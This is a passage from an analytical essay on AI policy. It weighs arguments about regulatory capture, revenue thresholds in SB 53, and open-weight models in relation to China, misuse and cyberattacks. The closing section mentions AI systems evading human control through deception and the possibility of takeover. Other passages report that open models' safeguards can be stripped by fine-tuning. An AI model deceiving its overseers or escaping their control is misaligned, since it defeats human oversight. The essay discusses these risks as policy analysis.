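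Many startups shared Denton's fears. Y Combinator, which funds young companies, and more than 130 founders signed a letter against the bill. Their opposition is evidence that they expected harm, but it doesn't show that the incumbents wanted the bill. The incumbents opposed it too, which makes it very hard to believe that they were secretly behind it. Their opposition doesn't prove that the bill would have left competition untouched, however, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its rivals more.

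Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning regulatory capture. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which resembles Denton's point about regulating use. But he also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, and regulating those models would bring small developers under the rules. Denton wants lawmakers to spare small firms and to stop judging models by size, but the bill spared small firms through its size threshold.

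### Revenue thresholds

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, mainly to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

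These thresholds answer most of Denton's complaint about cost. The $5 million in the earlier example would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and the laws probably cost less than that. A company could still limit its growth to stay under the threshold, as Americans for Prosperity's argument implies, but it would give up a lot of growth to avoid a small compliance burden. Legislators could also lower the threshold later.

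SB 53 also drops the duty to prevent harmful modified copies, so a developer can comply and still publish its weights. The law applies to both open and closed models. Meta's revenue brings it under the full law if it trains a large enough model, while a small developer of open models avoids the heaviest duties.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic supported SB 53. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

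Amodei's second point is stronger because it concerns the law rather than his motives. Anthropic may still benefit, because it had already published a safety framework and a law requiring one creates more new work for competitors that hadn't. But the competitors large enough to owe the full duties are companies like Google and Meta, not small startups. Jon Decker renewed Sacks's attack in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), citing Anthropic's support for liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. He gave no example of a startup that such a law had kept out of the market.

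Denton's argument has also persisted at Heritage. Bret Swanson, who directs its technology center, warns in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026) of "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts". He wrote this in July, after the White House had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. The controls are an awkward example of such capture, because they restricted Anthropic, the supposed beneficiary, which protested. Swanson's broader fear of a partnership between government and a few AI companies is more plausible. If officials decided case by case which models could be released, companies with large Washington offices would have an obvious advantage.

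His colleague Autumn Dorsey had argued seven months earlier that having no rules can also favor large firms. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) opposed a federal ban on state AI laws unless Congress first passed national standards. Without those standards, she wrote, a ban would let AI companies escape accountability for harm and give Americans less reason to trust their products. Her argument concerns accountability rather than market entry, so she and Swanson could both be right.

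The largest firms' lobbying fits her account better than Denton's. A trade body representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, AppleInsider reported. That August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were still trying to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A single national law could help startups too, since complying with fifty different state laws is a fixed cost that weighs most on small companies. But a ban on state laws with no national law to replace them would also spare the largest firms from regulation.

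### The rules Denton would accept

SB 53's requirements are close to the transparency duties Denton would accept for some closed models, except that they also apply to large open developers.

Denton prefers rules on use to rules on size, but rules on use don't automatically favor small firms. For example, a law against discrimination by hiring software can apply to a ten-person company that sells it, while a threshold of 10^26 operations never will. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination focused on consequential uses such as hiring and lending, so it needed a partial exemption for small businesses. Use-based rules may well target actual harm better, but they can be worse by Denton's own test of who bears the cost.

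*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues against the lighter scrutiny of open projects that Denton prefers. David Atkinson, a former lawyer for OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, thinks copyright, privacy and contract law should bind open developers as they bind closed ones, with only a narrow safe harbor for genuine non-commercial research. Denton never asked for an exemption from copyright, so the two disagree less than the title suggests. An exemption from transparency rules makes sense for OLMo, because its developer already publishes more than a regulator would be likely to demand. But the same exemption would let Meta withhold information about Llama, such as its training data, that Denton criticized closed developers for keeping secret.

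General consumer law avoids some of these problems because it requires no special licence or compute threshold. The FTC is now using it against the leading firms. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs over risks to consumers (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). An FTC official credited the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, with the investigation. It began that summer, at least six months after Denton stopped being the agency's chief technology officer.

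## Open release, China and misuse

Frederick and Denton's October 2023 article was mainly about China, and openness was only one of the tools they proposed for competing with it. They gave two reasons for refusing to cooperate with China. First, the American and Chinese governments want different things from AI. China uses it to flag people in Xinjiang for detention and, by their count, has surveillance relationships with 96 countries. Second, China steers civilian technology toward military goals, so American help to a Chinese company may end up helping the People's Liberation Army.

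The military reason is hard to reconcile with their advice that American companies open-source "elements" of their AI, because a PLA laboratory that can't get help from Google can still download whatever Google publishes. Publishing only "elements" could let companies hold back the dangerous parts, but the article doesn't identify them.

By May 2024, Denton had dropped the qualification. He wrote that the way to protect national security was to make sure AI carried American values, rather than to hide it "behind closed doors", and he called closed systems "a death sentence for our competitiveness".

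None of the four articles discusses Chinese developers or the Chinese military downloading American weights, or mentions that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. Other defenders of open models have answered both points.

The 2023 article's other two recommendations also have problems. Frederick and Denton wanted more American influence in the bodies that set international standards. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) points out that countries deciding how to regulate AI tend to copy existing rules, so places with stricter rules may have more say over standards. The light regulation Denton came to favor could therefore weaken American influence.

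They also wanted Congress to promote explainable AI, so that people affected by an algorithm could audit it. Open weights help only partly with this. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it amplifies a bias. The article's own example, Chinese algorithms that secretly sort people by ethnicity, is mostly a problem of power, because an explanation would confirm what the system does without giving anyone a way to stop it.

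### GPT-2's staged release

Denton twice cited GPT-2 as a good example of openness. In 2023 he and Frederick called the release of its smaller version "good practice", and in June 2024 he credited GPT-2 with inspiring a patent-claim generator and the game AI Dungeon.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, starting with 124 million parameters in February and ending with 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases let it study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within months but might change the plan if people used the 774-million-parameter version maliciously.

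The evidence on the risks of releasing GPT-2 was mixed. In a Cornell survey, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model.

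GPT-2's staged release is a precedent for openness and also for being ready to stop further releases. It doesn't show that release lets a developer "resolve" malicious uses, a hope expressed in the 2023 article. When a developer fixes a fault in ordinary software, users install the new version because they want the fix. A propagandist has no reason to install a safer GPT-2. If OpenAI had found serious misuse in August, it could have withheld the largest model, but the three smaller ones would have stayed in circulation.

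Withholding a model also has limits, because it works only until others catch up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of the company, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024, five months after Denton's last article, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It describes a paper by six researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions for intelligence work. They called the result ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use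 was unauthorized, but it could do little more.

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes another case besides ChatBIT, in which researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In one simulation, this improved the jamming program's scores by about 25 to 31 percent.

It is hard to tell how much any of this helped the Chinese military. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do. Its makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures. But those measures mostly score how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, which is weak evidence of whether an intelligence officer should rely on the model.

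Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president and one of Kapoor's co-authors, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is too narrow, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, which Meta had already done. Free model weights are therefore useful even to a laboratory with little data and few chips.

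Sources differ on which Llama it was. Reuters names Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first LLaMA, February 2023, and Just Security identifies the model as Llama 1. If Just Security is right, Meta never openly released the model. It offered the weights to approved researchers, and someone leaked them in March 2023.

In July 2024 the NTIA described a broader worry, that published weights could weaken US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The restrictions are meant to slow the training of powerful models, but a model with published weights has already been trained. A Chinese laboratory that downloads the weights needs chips only to run the model, which takes far fewer than training it. The NTIA thought the size of this effect was unknown.

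The opposing argument is that restriction would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. In *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, written for The Hill shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang made this argument more fully than Denton did. They feared that businesses and governments abroad would come to depend on Chinese laboratories if American developers stopped releasing their models openly. Just Security added that China already had models as good as the American open ones, so its use of an old Llama was no great threat.

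Both sides can be right, because the danger of a release depends on what China already has. A PLA researcher who can use Qwen or DeepSeek would gain very little from another middling American open model, but the weights of the best closed American model would give that researcher something new. Denton's claim that hiding the technology doesn't protect national security covers both cases, but it is much weaker for the best closed model.

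### The spread of Chinese models

Chinese open models have spread roughly as Brooks and Fang feared. When they wrote, Meta's Llama models had passed 350 million downloads. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that developers now build more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

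Download counts are an imperfect measure of use because they include automated and repeated downloads. Ramaswamy and Perault, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, write that Chinese open models reached 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. That number comes from a study with OpenRouter, which handles only a small share of the world's usage. Still, use of Chinese open models is clearly growing, and DeepSeek's share of Vercel's traffic in July 2026, which was a quarter, is consistent with that trend.

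Newer Chinese models have narrowed the quality gap with American ones. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. In April, Chan more cautiously estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind.

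Denton warned that keeping AI closed would cede leadership to countries that embraced open collaboration. That is close to what has happened with open models, but not with AI as a whole, because American closed models are still the most capable and earn far more money.

American restrictions didn't cause the shift either, because there weren't any on open weights. The Biden administration left open weights out of its final export rule on AI. Ramaswamy and Perault think earlier talk of restrictions discouraged developers. Chan points to commercial incentives instead, and his explanation fits Meta better, because the company kept Muse Wonder's weights private in October 2026, when Washington had been encouraging open releases for more than a year.

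Denton's hope that American technology would carry American values is also doubtful for open models. Brooks and Fang are right that Chinese law requires models to follow Communist Party doctrine and that Alibaba's models show signs of political censorship. A business that uses such a model unchanged may pass the censorship on. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, so its values are easy to replace. The ChatBIT researchers, for example, kept Llama's abilities but used them for a purpose Meta had forbidden.

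The popularity of Chinese models also weakens the 2023 article's case against cooperation. Chan reports that their safeguards are easier to bypass than those of American models. He wants the two governments to consider common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use. Frederick and Denton mostly objected to joint development and joint rule-writing, and a narrow arrangement like this would give the PLA little.

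### Washington and the industry letter

The federal government moved toward Denton's position in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan included a section on the need to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI". Chan credits the plan with recognizing that a shortage of good American open models lets China dominate the field. He suggests paying American laboratories to produce such models, which goes further than Denton's request that the government leave open developers alone.

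On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter in favor of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Their support is awkward for Denton, who had written in June 2024 of the "fervor" with which tech giants were moving to regulate open-source AI. It may be self-interested, though, because several of them rent out the computers that open models run on.

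The letter concedes, as Denton did not, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models of comparable capability because attackers already use advanced AI.

That reply doesn't quite show that the defenders' models must be open, since a closed model could find the same faults. But a hospital or bank may be unwilling to send confidential records to a supplier, or to defend itself with a model that can disappear, as Fable 5 did in June. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* makes a similar case for the Pentagon, which with open models could choose among competing suppliers and deploy AI more securely.

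### Marginal risk

Whether open models make misuse worse depends on what people could do without them. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk: the harm that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the threat already is without open models.
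3. Establish how well existing defenses work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that repeats facts about a disease from Wikipedia adds almost no risk by this method. Open image models, by contrast, let people without special skills make fake sexual images of real people on an ordinary laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the assessments in six of them incomplete.

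The NTIA used the same idea in July 2024. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, called this "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). Denton got the outcome he wanted, but the NTIA's reasoning allows for restrictions if new evidence supports them.

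The NTIA admitted that, under its approach, evidence of danger may appear only after a developer has released a model and can no longer withdraw it. The agency therefore suggested watching the leading closed models, whose abilities tend to reach open models within months or years.

Using the previous release as the baseline can also mislead, because small increases in danger can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved at the start. The NTIA warned against reasoning that an unsafe model is fine to distribute because equally unsafe ones exist.

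### Attackers and defenders in 2026

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. They rated the risk as low partly because they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

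The evidence has since changed. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models, so open weights are only part of the explanation, and nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without open weights.

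The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses and hadn't gained abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. That doesn't make the marginal risk zero, because a criminal who can attack a hundred organizations instead of ten will do more damage with the same methods.

Open models are attractive for misuse partly because users can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning, and no supplier is watching who might block their accounts. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to strip its safety controls.

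Open models have also helped defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, and limited it to selected organizations to give defenders a head start. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results with older open-weight models. R Street concludes that restricting one model doesn't keep others from having the same ability. That seems right, but it also means that attackers could have used the same open-weight models.

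Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes him as saying that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne was talking about AI in general, not open models.

A patch protects only the organizations that install it. The NCSC's warning was mainly about organizations that neglect basic security, and the assumption that defenders will invest looks weakest for them. Open models probably help a well-staffed software project and hurt a small firm that hasn't updated its systems in a year. An American ban on open releases would do little for that firm now, because criminals can keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded. A ban could matter more for a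 future model with abilities that no open model has yet.

### Corporate power and superintelligence

Denton hardly considered misuse when he ranked the dangers of AI. In Compact he compared the "speculative" risk of a sentient superintelligence with the "all-too-immediate danger of unaccountable tech giants", and judged the second to be the real threat. Criminal use of cheap models is neither of these, and by late 2026 there was better evidence of harm from it than there had been of harm from Google's chatbot when he wrote.

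The word "sentient" also makes the first danger too easy to dismiss, because a system could escape its operators' control without feeling anything. The federal definition that the NTIA worked from doesn't mention sentience. It lists evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities a model might have, along with helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Denton called such scenarios speculative when setting priorities for lawmakers. Kapoor and colleagues used the same word, but only to leave AI takeover out of the scope of their paper.

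His ranking is harder to defend because the two dangers aren't equally reversible. Courts can break up a monopoly and customers can leave a supplier, as many of Vercel's did within weeks, but nobody can recall a published model. Even a fairly unlikely disaster can therefore justify caution about releasing the most capable weights. Denton's best reply would be that a company with a large enough lead in AI might become too powerful for courts or customers to restrain. He came close to saying so when he wrote that closed AI gives Big Tech "the ability to define our future". But that reply also assumes that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, which makes the risk he called speculative harder to set aside.
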